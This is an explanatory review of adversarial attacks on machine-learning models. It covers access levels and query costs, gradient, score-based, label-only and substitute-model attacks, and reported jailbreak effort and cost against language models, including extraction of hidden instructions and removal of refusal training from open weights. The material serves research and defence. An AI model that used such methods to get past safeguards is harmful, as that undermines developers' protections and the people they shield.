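# White-box and black-box attacks on machine-learning models, and the cost of reconnaissance

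## Access levels and what an attack costs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces much of the subject back to spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, showed that a sender could alter a message so that the simple statistical filters of the time misclassified it. By 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues had found a general method that also works on neural networks but requires access to the model's internals. An attacker with a copy of the model can prepare the whole attack offline, while one who can only send inputs and read the outputs has to gather information first, which takes extra effort.

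### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

Most of the research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as malware and harmless files, or the ten digits. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", describes a classifier as a function of two things. The first is the input x, represented as a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel. The second is θ, the list of numbers that make up the model's parameters, or weights. The output is usually one probability for each class.

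Training means finding a good θ. The developer collects examples x with their correct answers y and chooses a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that is small when the model gives the right class a high probability and large when it does not. A training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats both steps many times.

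An attacker can run the same calculation the other way round. The weights now stay fixed, the slopes are those of the input features, and every feature moves a little in the direction that makes the loss worse. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the list of slopes, "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each slope, and ε sets how far every feature moves.

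A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten numerals, is an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The attack changes each of the 784 pixels by at most ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss rises by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes with respect to each pixel, which can be large even when ε is small. A person still reads the altered digit correctly, but Papernot and colleagues report that a classifier with close to the best accuracy of its time misread 89.4% of such images. A later method alters only a few pixels. It changed 4% of them on average, about 31, and 97% of the time the classifier assigned the digit to the class the attacker had chosen.

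The altered image is an adversarial example, an input changed, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Adversarial examples can also be physical objects. Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on eyeglass frames that misled a face-recognition system when somebody wore them. With chatbots, a forbidden output is a reply that the developer has tried to block. Vassilev and colleagues describe a chatbot that refused a request in plain English but complied when a term in it was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

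The formula includes the weights, θ, so anyone who has them can calculate the slopes without contacting the target. Anyone else must estimate the slopes, take them from another model, or attack without them.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means the attacker has full knowledge of a model, including its architecture (the layout of the calculation) and its weights, and so can compute gradients offline. Black-box access means the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's internals. Grey-box access is anything in between. A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the output it returns.

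Papers define these terms somewhat differently. Papernot and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they have even some information about the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge, including the training data, and call an attacker who has the parameters but not the data grey-box. Taken literally, this second definition makes anyone who downloads an openly released model a grey-box attacker if the developer kept the data back. For adversarial examples, it is more sensible to base the distinction on access to the weights, because the gradient formula uses θ and a single input, not the training set.

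A grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, hold data that resemble the training data, or know how the system turns raw files into features. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, adds knowledge of some of the training settings and of the public model that the developer fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job) to produce the target.

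For the black-box case, Salem and colleagues use an oracle, a sealed function that accepts an input and returns an answer. How much an attacker learns from each query depends heavily on what the answer contains. Score feedback includes the model's confidence or probabilities, while label-only feedback gives just the final decision. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacks score-based and decision-based. Suppose a spammer changes one word and the filter's score drops from 0.97 to 0.94. The change helped, so the spammer keeps it and tries another. If the filter returned only "spam" both times, the spammer would learn almost nothing until a message came close enough to the border for the answer to flip. Some real spam filters and auto-completion systems withhold their confidence values.

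Language models allow finer grades of access than these. Some interfaces let the user set the temperature (how random the output is) or a logit bias (a bonus or penalty on chosen pieces of text), and some return log probabilities or several candidate replies. Each of these features gives an attacker more control or information than a single text reply does.

An attacker's knowledge is also separate from their capabilities. A thief with a copy of a bank's fraud detector has white-box knowledge but still has to get a transaction into the bank's system. For predictive models such as classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have: controlling the training data, controlling its labels, controlling the model's parameters, changing the source code, altering the deployed model's inputs, and submitting queries. The first four let an attacker tamper with the model itself,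 which is a different kind of attack from adversarial examples. Adversarial examples depend on control over inputs, and the black-box methods usually depend on queries as well.

### Where real attackers stand

Real attackers usually have some knowledge of a model, but not full knowledge, because information about models leaks out in ordinary ways. Developers compress models and ship them on smartphones, where, as Papernot and colleagues point out, reverse engineering may recover the internals. Organisations often take an open-source architecture and train it on their own data, according to *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date. An outsider who recognises the architecture then has partial knowledge of the model. Many products also call the same hosted model, so an attacker can look for weaknesses through its public interface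 and then attack a product built on it.

There is little sign that real attackers use the mathematics above. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack. They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages. Of 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain, 100 were adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. However, the sample would have missed any page that fooled the detector with confidence, and gradient attacks prepared offline also leave the least evidence. Still, other records support the same conclusion. In the last half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes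 and pictures of other people. MITRE, which grades techniques by maturity, gives manual modification of inputs its highest grade, "Realized", but gives white-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and transfer from another model only "Demonstrated".

In some settings the attacker has less than black-box access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. These systems are not designed to answer outsiders' queries, and the paper cites the view that the most practical attack on them is to change the traffic without any knowledge of the model or any feedback.

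Vassilev and colleagues write that the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A defence that survives an attacker with the weights should also survive one without them.

### What the attacker pays

An attack can require queries, money, computing, training data and skilled time, and it can expose the attacker. For the defender, the useful distinction is between work done on the attacker's own machines and activity that leaves a trace with the defender.

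An attacker's computing is mostly hidden from the target. Computing one gradient for one image takes little work, but longer searches and the training of substitute models (models that stand in for the target while the attacker prepares) can take one or many graphics processors. More computing can also bring diminishing returns. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) varied how many candidate changes an attack tried at each step and found that adding candidates helped less after a certain point, because the gradient had already identified the places worth changing. Attackers who rent machines leave records with the cloud provider, though not with the target. MITRE notes that consumer hardware can be hard to trace.

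Training data matter to an attacker who has to build a substitute model. Public datasets are often enough to start with, but collecting them may not be private. Some datasets require an account or a written request, and a victim that hosts the files gets some information about who downloaded them.

Of the resources an attack requires, skilled time is the one that white-box access reduces least. Published research code makes the standard attacks easy to run on images. Attacks on program files or network traffic are harder, because the altered file still has to run and the altered traffic still has to do its work. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies in which methods carried over from images produced examples that could not exist in practice. Even with the model's weights, someone has to work out which features can change together.

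Queries are the clearest example of an attack resource whose use the defender can observe. Each one takes time, often carries a fee, and passes through the defender's computers, which may log it. The defender can also limit the number of queries. Salem and colleagues model this limit as an oracle with a counter, which answers N times and then returns nothing. They remark that most formal definitions in their field place no limit on the attacker's resources, so a proof or an attack result stated in those terms gives little indication of what resources the attacker would need.

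Exposure is the risk of being noticed and of what follows. If the defender's monitoring flags a query as suspicious, the attacker may lose the account, or the defender may fix the weakness before the attack is ready. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned over malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders were misusing Claude as a tool, not attacking the model, but an attacker who probes a model through a hosted service also risks a ban.

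All of this takes money, and some of the spending reduces the attacker's other burdens. MITRE describes commercial proxy services that resell access to AI models and spread the traffic over many accounts and cloud platforms, which makes malicious use harder to detect. A patient attacker can also use queries to remove the need for more of them. Salem and colleagues observe that a black-box attacker who steals the model through its interface can then continue as a white-box attacker. An attacker's access level is therefore a starting point and can change with effort.

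### Reconnaissance as a stage of the attack

In computer security, an intruder usually begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out which services a network runs and on what software. In machine learning, the word means gathering information about a target model before attacking it, by queries or by other means. Papernot and colleagues already used it in 2016, both for probing a deployed model and for studying a substitute offline.

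*ATLAS* takes its structure from *ATT&CK*, MITRE's older catalogue of computer network intrusions. The July 2026 edition has 16 tactics, or attacker goals. Fourteen, including Reconnaissance, have counterparts in *ATT&CK*. The exceptions are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Someone attacking a classifier might research the target (Reconnaissance), obtain computers, accounts and data (Resource Development), gain access to the model (AI Model Access), train substitutes and craft the adversarial inputs (AI Attack Staging), and then use those inputs to evade, for instance, a malware detector (Defense Evasion).

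Reconnaissance can be passive or active. In passive reconnaissance, the attacker reads research papers, preprints and company blogs, which can reveal the architecture, the software and sometimes the intended use of the interface. The target is unlikely to notice this. In active reconnaissance, the attacker interacts with the victim's systems, either by scanning for open network ports or by emailing a service address and judging from the reply whether an AI agent handles the inbox.

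Queries to the model are harder to assign to one stage of an attack. According to MITRE, an attacker can use the same interface to learn the type of model and its output classes, to craft and check an attack, and to deliver it. A defender often cannot tell which purpose a single query serves. Checking the attack may take very few queries, or none if the attacker has an offline copy, and one check can be enough for attacks on many devices that run the same model.

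The table sets out the position at each level of access.

| Access | What the attacker knows | What the attacker must still find out | What the defender can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights, hence exact gradients | Whether the deployed system matches the copy, and which other checks surround the model | Perhaps the theft or download of the weights; none of the offline preparation; the finished attack when it arrives |
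| Grey-box | A part, such as the architecture, similar data or the public model behind the target | The weights, or a substitute close enough to replace them | Downloads from the defender's own servers, any test queries, and the finished attack |
| Black-box, score feedback | The answers to its own queries, with confidence values | How the score responds to changes in the input | Every query, including those that only gather information |
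| Black-box, label-only feedback | The answers to its own queries, as bare decisions | Where the border between classes runs, and which way to cross it | Every query, and usually more of them |

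## How many queries an attack needs at each level of access

The fast gradient sign method alters an image in a single step, but an attacker with the weights usually does better with many small ones, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the current image. The standard many-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class and so raises the loss for the right class, y. A targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen class instead, so the plus sign becomes a minus.

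In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues used this update on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They let each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by at most 8 over ten steps of size 1. At each step, the attacker's program computes the gradient for the image as altered so far, raises or lowers every value by 1, and clips any value that is now more than 8 from its original. In targeted attacks on two networks, a single large step succeeded on 23.5% and 27.6% of the images, while ten small steps succeeded on all of them.

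A ten-step white-box attack takes ten gradient computations and no queries to the defender's model, because the attacker has the image, its label and a copy of the model on their own machine. The attacker can also test the finished image on this copy and discard it if it fails, so the first input the defender receives can be one that has already fooled the model.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

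If the target returns scores, an attacker without the weights can measure how they respond to small changes, which is what a slope describes. The method of finite differences does this for one input value at a time:

slope of value i ≈ [g(x + δeᵢ) − g(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

The symbol eᵢ means that only value i changes, δ is a small amount, and g is a quantity the attacker can calculate from the scores. For g, Bhagoji and colleagues use the difference between the log probabilities of the right class and the most likely wrong class. If g is 2.003 when the attacker raises one value by 0.01, and 1.997 when the attacker lowers it by 0.01 from its original value, the estimated slope is 0.006 / 0.02, or 0.3.

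Estimating the slope for one value this way takes two queries. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so estimating the whole gradient takes 6,144 queries, and ten steps take 61,440. A 224×224 colour image, a common input size for larger classifiers, has 150,528 values and needs 301,056 queries per step. At ten queries a second, one step would take more than eight hours and ten steps about three and a half days. A one-sided version, which compares each change with the score of the unaltered image, halves the count but measures the slopes less accurately. With either version, the attacker has to start again for each new image, because the slopes depend on the image.

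The table gives the untargeted results of Bhagoji and colleagues on one CIFAR-10 network with 32 layers.

| Attack | Queries per image | Images misclassified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, ten steps | 0 | 100% | not given |
| Finite differences, one step | 6,144 | 86.0% | 3.3 seconds |
| Finite differences, ten steps | 61,440 | 100% | 32.1 seconds |
| Values in groups of eight, one step | 768 | 66.8% | 0.43 seconds |
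| Values in groups of eight, ten steps | 7,680 | 99.0% | 4.2 seconds |

The times come from a model running on the researchers' own hardware, and a commercial service would answer more slowly. With enough queries, hiding the weights made no measurable difference to the outcome. The ten-step attack with estimated gradients matched the white-box attack and altered the images by almost exactly the same amount.

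The two attacks also had similar success rates when Bhagoji and colleagues tested them on networks with adversarial training, a defence that includes adversarial examples in the training data. The most resistant network was a digit classifier, which the white-box attack fooled on 11.0% of images and the finite-difference attack on 11.6%. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training, the rates were 57.3% and 54.6%. Adversarial training protected the digit classifier from both attacks, and keeping its weights secret only increased the number of queries needed, from zero to about 62,000 per image.

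### Getting by with fewer queries

In 2017, Chen and colleagues published ZOO, the first finite-difference attack on neural networks. It used about 1.5 million queries per handwritten digit and 510,000 per CIFAR-10 photograph. Most later work on score feedback tried to reduce these numbers, and it succeeded because an attacker does not need an accurate slope for every pixel.

The simplest way to reduce the number of queries is to group values. The attacker picks eight values at random, moves them together, and divides the resulting change in score by eight to get the group's average slope. The 3,072 values of a small photograph make 384 groups, which take 768 queries at two per group. For the 224×224 image, the same group size would reduce 301,056 queries to 37,632. Grouping makes the gradient less accurate. A value whose own slope runs against its group's average moves the wrong way, which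 is why a single step fooled the network on 66.8% of images instead of 86.0%. Repeating the step recovered most of the lost success, probably because each new step draws new groups and the errors partly cancel. The finished images differed from the originals by about a fifth more on the researchers' measure of distortion.

An attacker who has suitable data can replace random groups with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which typical images vary most. Using 400 of these directions requires 800 queries. Bhagoji and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than random groups in a single targeted step but worse over ten steps, where it succeeded on 81% and 72% of images for the two networks, compared with 97% and 94% for random groups. A third method moves the whole image in one random direction. It needs only two queries per step, whatever the size of the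 image, but takes thousands of steps.

The same researchers tried random grouping on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose filter for sexual content returned a confidence value for every category. The attack changed the filter's decision on 20 of 21 test images (95.2%), using about 200 queries and one minute per image. The sample was small and the service has had years to change, but the result shows that an outsider with no knowledge of the training data could once carry out such an attack with a few hundred queries.

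These methods depend on seeing very small changes in the score. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks succeeded on more than 28.0% of images. However, they did not adjust the attack settings, and an attacker who noticed the rounding could try larger changes.

Random search does not use slopes. The attacker proposes a change, uses one query to check the score, and keeps the change only if the score moves the right way. How well this works depends on the proposals, since changing one pixel rarely matters and random noise over the whole image mostly cancels out. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes changes to square patches at random positions and keeps the alteration close to the maximum permitted size throughout. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its untargeted version needed 1.8 to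 3 times fewer queries on average than a strong recent competing attack.

Square Attack could also beat gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. Some networks have gradients that are close to zero or point in unhelpful directions even though adversarial examples lie nearby. This condition, called gradient masking, hinders gradient-based attacks but doesn't affect the random search that Square Attack uses. The result shows the limits of particular gradient attacks, but white-box access is still an advantage because an attacker with the weights can run Square Attack on a copy of the model without querying the target.

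*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reports that random search had become the leading approach when the size of the alteration was fixed and the target returned all its scores. It also notes that some methods found many untargeted adversarial examples in fewer than 100 queries.

### When the target returns only a label

A score with six decimal places can take a million values, so it can carry up to about 20 bits of information. Most of those bits are useless to the attacker, but together they let the attacker compare two nearly identical images. The answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image still counts as a dog, carries at most one bit. It usually carries much less, because the attacker can predict the answer when the image is far from the border between two classes.

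Label-only attacks therefore tend to start with an image that the target already misclassifies and move it towards the original, keeping the wrong label throughout. Repeatedly halving the straight line between the two images locates the border to within about a thousandth of the line's length in ten queries. The next step takes most of the queries. The image at the border still looks little like the original, and the attacker has to work out which way to move it along the border to bring the two closer. Each trial move shows only whether the image still has the wrong label.

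The first label-only attack on neural networks, by Brendel and colleagues in 2018, took up to 1.2 million queries to settle on an adversarial example. Bhagoji and colleagues report that it needed ten times as many queries as their own score-based method to achieve the same distortion on images of similar size. Later label-only attacks, which use better ways to estimate the direction of the decision boundary or apply random search, need far fewer queries, but still more than score-based attacks. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack had a 20% success rate within 10,000 queries, while attacks using full scores succeeded almost every time within the same limit.

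Many commercial services return partial information, such as confidence values for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a target that reveals only its top class and the confidence in it, and allowed up to 100,000 queries for each targeted attack. Their version did much better than the one earlier attack designed for this setting, but usually did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the confidence value. Having the confidence value cannot hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it, so the result must reflect the immaturity of the methods. All of these measured counts are best read as upper limits, since future attacks may need fewer queries.

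### Lower limits from theory

A defender would like to know the minimum number of queries that any attack needs, including attacks that nobody has invented. Lowd and Meek (2005) asked a version of this question about spam filters. Their attacker sees only the filter's decisions and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through. Each change to the blocked message carries a penalty, and the attacker tries to find a message that gets through with nearly the lowest possible penalty. They consider a type of classifier easy to attack if the number of queries grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, whereas exponential growth would soon make the attack impractical.

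Linear classifiers are among the easy cases. A linear message filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. An attacker who has found a message right at the threshold can change one feature and measure, by repeated halving, how far a second feature must move to bring the message back to the threshold. This gives the ratio of the two weights. With 1,000 features and about ten queries for each, the attacker can learn roughly what they need from some 10,000 yes-or-no answers. Nelson and colleagues later extended the approach to classifiers in which one of two classes forms a convex region, meaning a region without dents or holes. Modern neural networks are neither linear nor convex in this sense, so these results do not establish how many queries an attack on them needs.

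Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of a scale measured by the number of queries an attacker is allowed. An attacker with no queries knows nothing about the particular classifier, while one with unlimited queries would know its answer to every possible input. They define the query complexity of an attack as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker do at least half as much damage as the best white-box attacker. Damage is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attacker has altered them.

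Their theorem gives a lower limit on that number:

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

Here κ is the attacker's permitted chance of failure. If the developer trained the classifier many times, each time on a new random sample of data, any fixed rule for altering inputs would do enough damage to defeat some of the resulting classifiers but not others. The quantity s is the share that the best single rule would defeat.

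The proof is a counting argument. An attacker who receives q yes-or-no answers can see at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can reach at most 2^q different rules. Each rule defeats at most a share s of the possible classifiers, so together they defeat at most 2^q · s. For the attacker to succeed with probability 1 − κ, that product must be at least 1 − κ, and rearranging gives the theorem. Głuch and Urbanke describe s as a measure of entropy, or unpredictability, in the decision boundary. If training can produce many very different boundaries, no single rule works against many of them, and the attacker needs more queries to identify the one in use.

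The theorem assumes two classes that do not overlap. It also assumes that the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct answers and the training method, but not which examples the developer drew for training or any random numbers used in the process. Assuming such a strong attacker makes the lower limit more convincing, because a real attacker who knows less needs at least as many queries.

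Other assumptions make the attacker's job harder than it often is. The target gives only yes-or-no answers, whereas scores could reveal far more with each query. After the last query, the attacker must commit to one rule for altering all future inputs. The attacker must also achieve half of the best possible damage across the whole distribution. A fraudster may need to get only one transaction through, and the theorem does not give the number of queries needed for that.

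The logarithm also keeps the guaranteed minimum number of queries small. If the best rule defeats only one classifier in a million and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, the minimum is log₂(990,000), which rounds up to 20 queries. If one rule works against half of the possible classifiers, the minimum drops to a single query. Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, which is why substitute models are useful, and in such cases the theorem guarantees the defender almost no protection.

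Głuch and Urbanke obtain stronger guarantees on artificial tasks. In one, the data are points on two parallel line segments, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Each part of the boundary depends only on nearby examples, so learning one part reveals little about the rest, and the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. A classifier that separates the same segments with a straight line is far easier to attack, because two searches by repeated halving find two points on the line, regardless of the number of training examples.

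Their second task is to separate two spheres, one inside the other, in d-dimensional space, using a simple neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. For a simplified model of the network's errors, they prove that the number of queries an attack needs must grow at least in proportion to d. They expect a number proportional to d² to be enough, because describing an ellipsoid takes about that many values. They do not prove a comparable minimum for the large networks in commercial use, and the measured attacks suggest that any such minimum would be low for image classifiers that return full scores.

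### How published comparisons mislead

Suya and colleagues collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, published or posted between 2014 and 2023, and sorted them by what the attacker knows. Many of the papers compared a new attack with an older one that had less information. One method had access to four substitute models and needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four models, preparing adversarial examples on them first and using queries only for the images on which this failed. Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for the first method.

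This makes a query count hard to interpret on its own. The attacker in the last comparison cut the average number of queries twentyfold by starting with useful models, so most of the reduction came from resources that a query count does not include.

Attacks prepared entirely on substitute models use no queries while they run, and researchers often compare them after a fixed number of steps, such as 10 or 40. Suya and colleagues object that attackers have no reason to stop there. One attack succeeded less than 20% of the time at first but reached nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. When they gave each method 30 minutes per batch of images instead of a fixed number of steps, an attack that had looked slightly worse than a rival did better because it ran nearly twice as fast. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off and reporting computing time as well as queries.

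Many tests are also too easy to show which attack is better, because untargeted attacks on ordinary networks succeed almost every time if the permitted alteration is large enough. Targeted attacks, smaller alterations and adversarially trained networks make the differences between attacks clearer. In some of the harder tests, success rates fell below 60%.

Finally, researchers have concentrated on situations that are convenient to study. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed specifically for targets that return scores for the top few classes, although they consider this the most likely case in practice. They also found little work on attackers who have plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's training data. A real outsider is probably closer to this position than to having no data or a perfect sample.

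### Language models

The image results above date mostly from 2017 to 2023. Much of the current work concerns chatbots and other language models, where the attacker often wants a jailbreak, an input that draws out a forbidden reply. Attackers can't make the small, continuous changes to text that finite differences rely on, because words are discrete. But they can still compare the replies to different wordings, and the number of queries needed still depends on how much they learn from each reply.

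Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this with mutual information, the average number of bits that one reply reveals about whatever the attacker wants to know. They propose a lower limit on the number of queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/p) / I

Here p is the permitted chance of failure and I is the mutual information per query. For a 1% chance of failure, the numerator is about 6.6. An interface that leaks a tenth of a bit per query would require at least 67 queries, and one that leaks a hundredth of a bit would require at least 665.

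The formula does not hold in every case. If one reply reveals a yes-or-no fact without error, I is one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. It is more useful as a rule of thumb for noisy replies, where the attacker has to gather evidence gradually. For a secret with many equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also give a limit that avoids this problem. It is roughly the number of bits needed to identify the secret divided by the number leaked per query.

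Their experiments support the rule of thumb. They attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4, with three aims: to obtain the hidden instructions a developer gives a model, to get past its safeguards, and to recover text it was supposed to have forgotten. They stopped each attack after 2,000 queries if it had not succeeded. An attacker who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Access to the model's numerical scores for its possible next words, known as logits, reduced the number to about a hundred, and access to its full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

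For attackers who used the replies to choose their next query, doubling the leaked information cut the number of queries needed by about half on all seven models. The extra information made little difference to attackers who kept rewording the same request without regard to the replies. Lowering the randomness of the model's output raised the number of queries needed, because the replies then revealed less.

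These figures are good evidence of the direction of the effect but weaker evidence of its size. Kaneko and Baldwin put the combined benefit of logits and visible reasoning at about tenfold in one place and up to a hundredfold in another. One of their two adaptive methods normally uses gradients computed from a model's weights, so the counts do not describe a purely black-box attacker. They counted a jailbreak as successful whenever an automatic filter marked the reply as harmful, even if the reply was too inaccurate to help anybody. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

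A written reply contains many words, so it can reveal more than the one bit in a yes-or-no answer. *Spore* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from language models, and reports extracting between 1 and 1.5 bits per query from GPT-5.4. The upper figure is a reference value based on observation, so a better attack might exceed it.

Query counts leave out the time people spend designing an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures that time. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests and yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, both attacked with requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse. Jailbreaking the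 first took an expert 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The testers expect a novice would need far longer.

The fortyfold difference comes from the safeguards, not the level of access. AISI attributes the improvement to further safety training, separate programs that monitor conversations, and faster repair of known weaknesses. It found hardly any relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. The same model could also be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing, in which the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined.

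Most of that effort is unnecessary with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI reports very short attack times for them, comparable to those for the less well-defended hosted systems. Someone who has the weights can, with little effort, remove the training that makes a model refuse or switch off any separate monitoring program. The developer cannot repair the weakness in copies that other people already hold.

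In July 2026 the American non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results as the dollar cost of reliably jailbreaking each model. The testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 designed with expert guidance. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject area.

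Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of attempts on each. Where attacks do work, expert guidance can replace many queries. The 1,000 random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, while the 500 guided ones produced 385 and 231.

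The $14,200 figure applies only to known techniques. An attacker who invents a new one may pay less, as AISI's expert did in 7 hours against the better-defended of its two systems. The attacker also doesn't have to pay again for every request, because a universal jailbreak keeps working until the developer notices and blocks it. If that takes long enough, even several thousand dollars comes to very little per request. By contrast, the queries spent on one adversarial image usually help little with the next.

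## Attacks built on a substitute model, and what each secret is worth

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can still compute gradients on a different model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it, and sends the resulting adversarial example to the target. If the example fools the target too, the attack has transferred. Such an attack may need no queries, but it needs data, computing power and good guesses about how the target works.

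An attacker who can query the target may train the substitute on the target's answers, which requires queries only during training. An attacker who has no access, or who wants to avoid notice, can train on data from elsewhere or use a model published by someone else. The defender then sees nothing until the attack arrives, and the attacker cannot check beforehand whether it will work. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) therefore reports, for each attack, both the success rate the attacker observes on their own classifier and the rate the attack would achieve against the victim.

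### Why an attack transfers

The formula for the fast gradient sign method shows what transfer requires. Let gᵢ be the slope of the target's loss for pixel i, and sᵢ the slope of the substitute's loss for the same pixel. The attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the substitute, so the target's loss changes by approximately

change ≈ ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(sᵢ)

Changing a pixel raises the target's loss where the substitute's slope and the target's slope have the same sign, and lowers it where the signs differ. Suppose the target's slopes are all the same size and the signs agree on a share a of the pixels. The loss then rises by (2a − 1) times as much as it would if the attacker had the target's weights. Random guessing gives a = 0.5 and no rise. Agreement on 60% of pixels gives a fifth of the full rise, which may be enough, because a white-box attack often raises the loss much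 more than necessary.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) found that the gradients of its substitute models correlated with those of the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) calls the reasons for such agreement between separately trained models unknown, but cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that the cause lies in the data. On this account, a dataset contains patterns that help to predict the right class but that small changes to the input can destroy, and models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, whatever their architecture.

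That would explain why attacks can also transfer between quite different techniques, such as neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites experiments in which transfer failed even though the models did have adversarial examples.

Targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that transferable untargeted examples were easy to find, but that a second model rarely gave targeted examples the label the attacker had chosen. For the many security classifiers with only two classes, such as malicious and harmless, the two kinds of attack are the same, because each input has only one possible wrong label.

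### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that trained models on data its customers uploaded. They supplied 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy after 36 hours. They could not see its architecture, weights or training method, and the classifier answered each query with only a label.

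The researchers sent a small set of images to the target for labelling, then trained a first substitute on the labelled images. They used the substitute's gradients to find which changes to each image would most affect the substitute's answer, and made those changes. They then asked the target to label the new images and trained the substitute again on the enlarged set. Choosing the images this way matters, because substitutes trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

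In one test, the researchers drew ten examples of each digit on a laptop trackpad as the starting set. Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled images. The substitute classified only 67.00% of test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A second substitute, which started from 150 digits from the MNIST test set, reached 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial examples.

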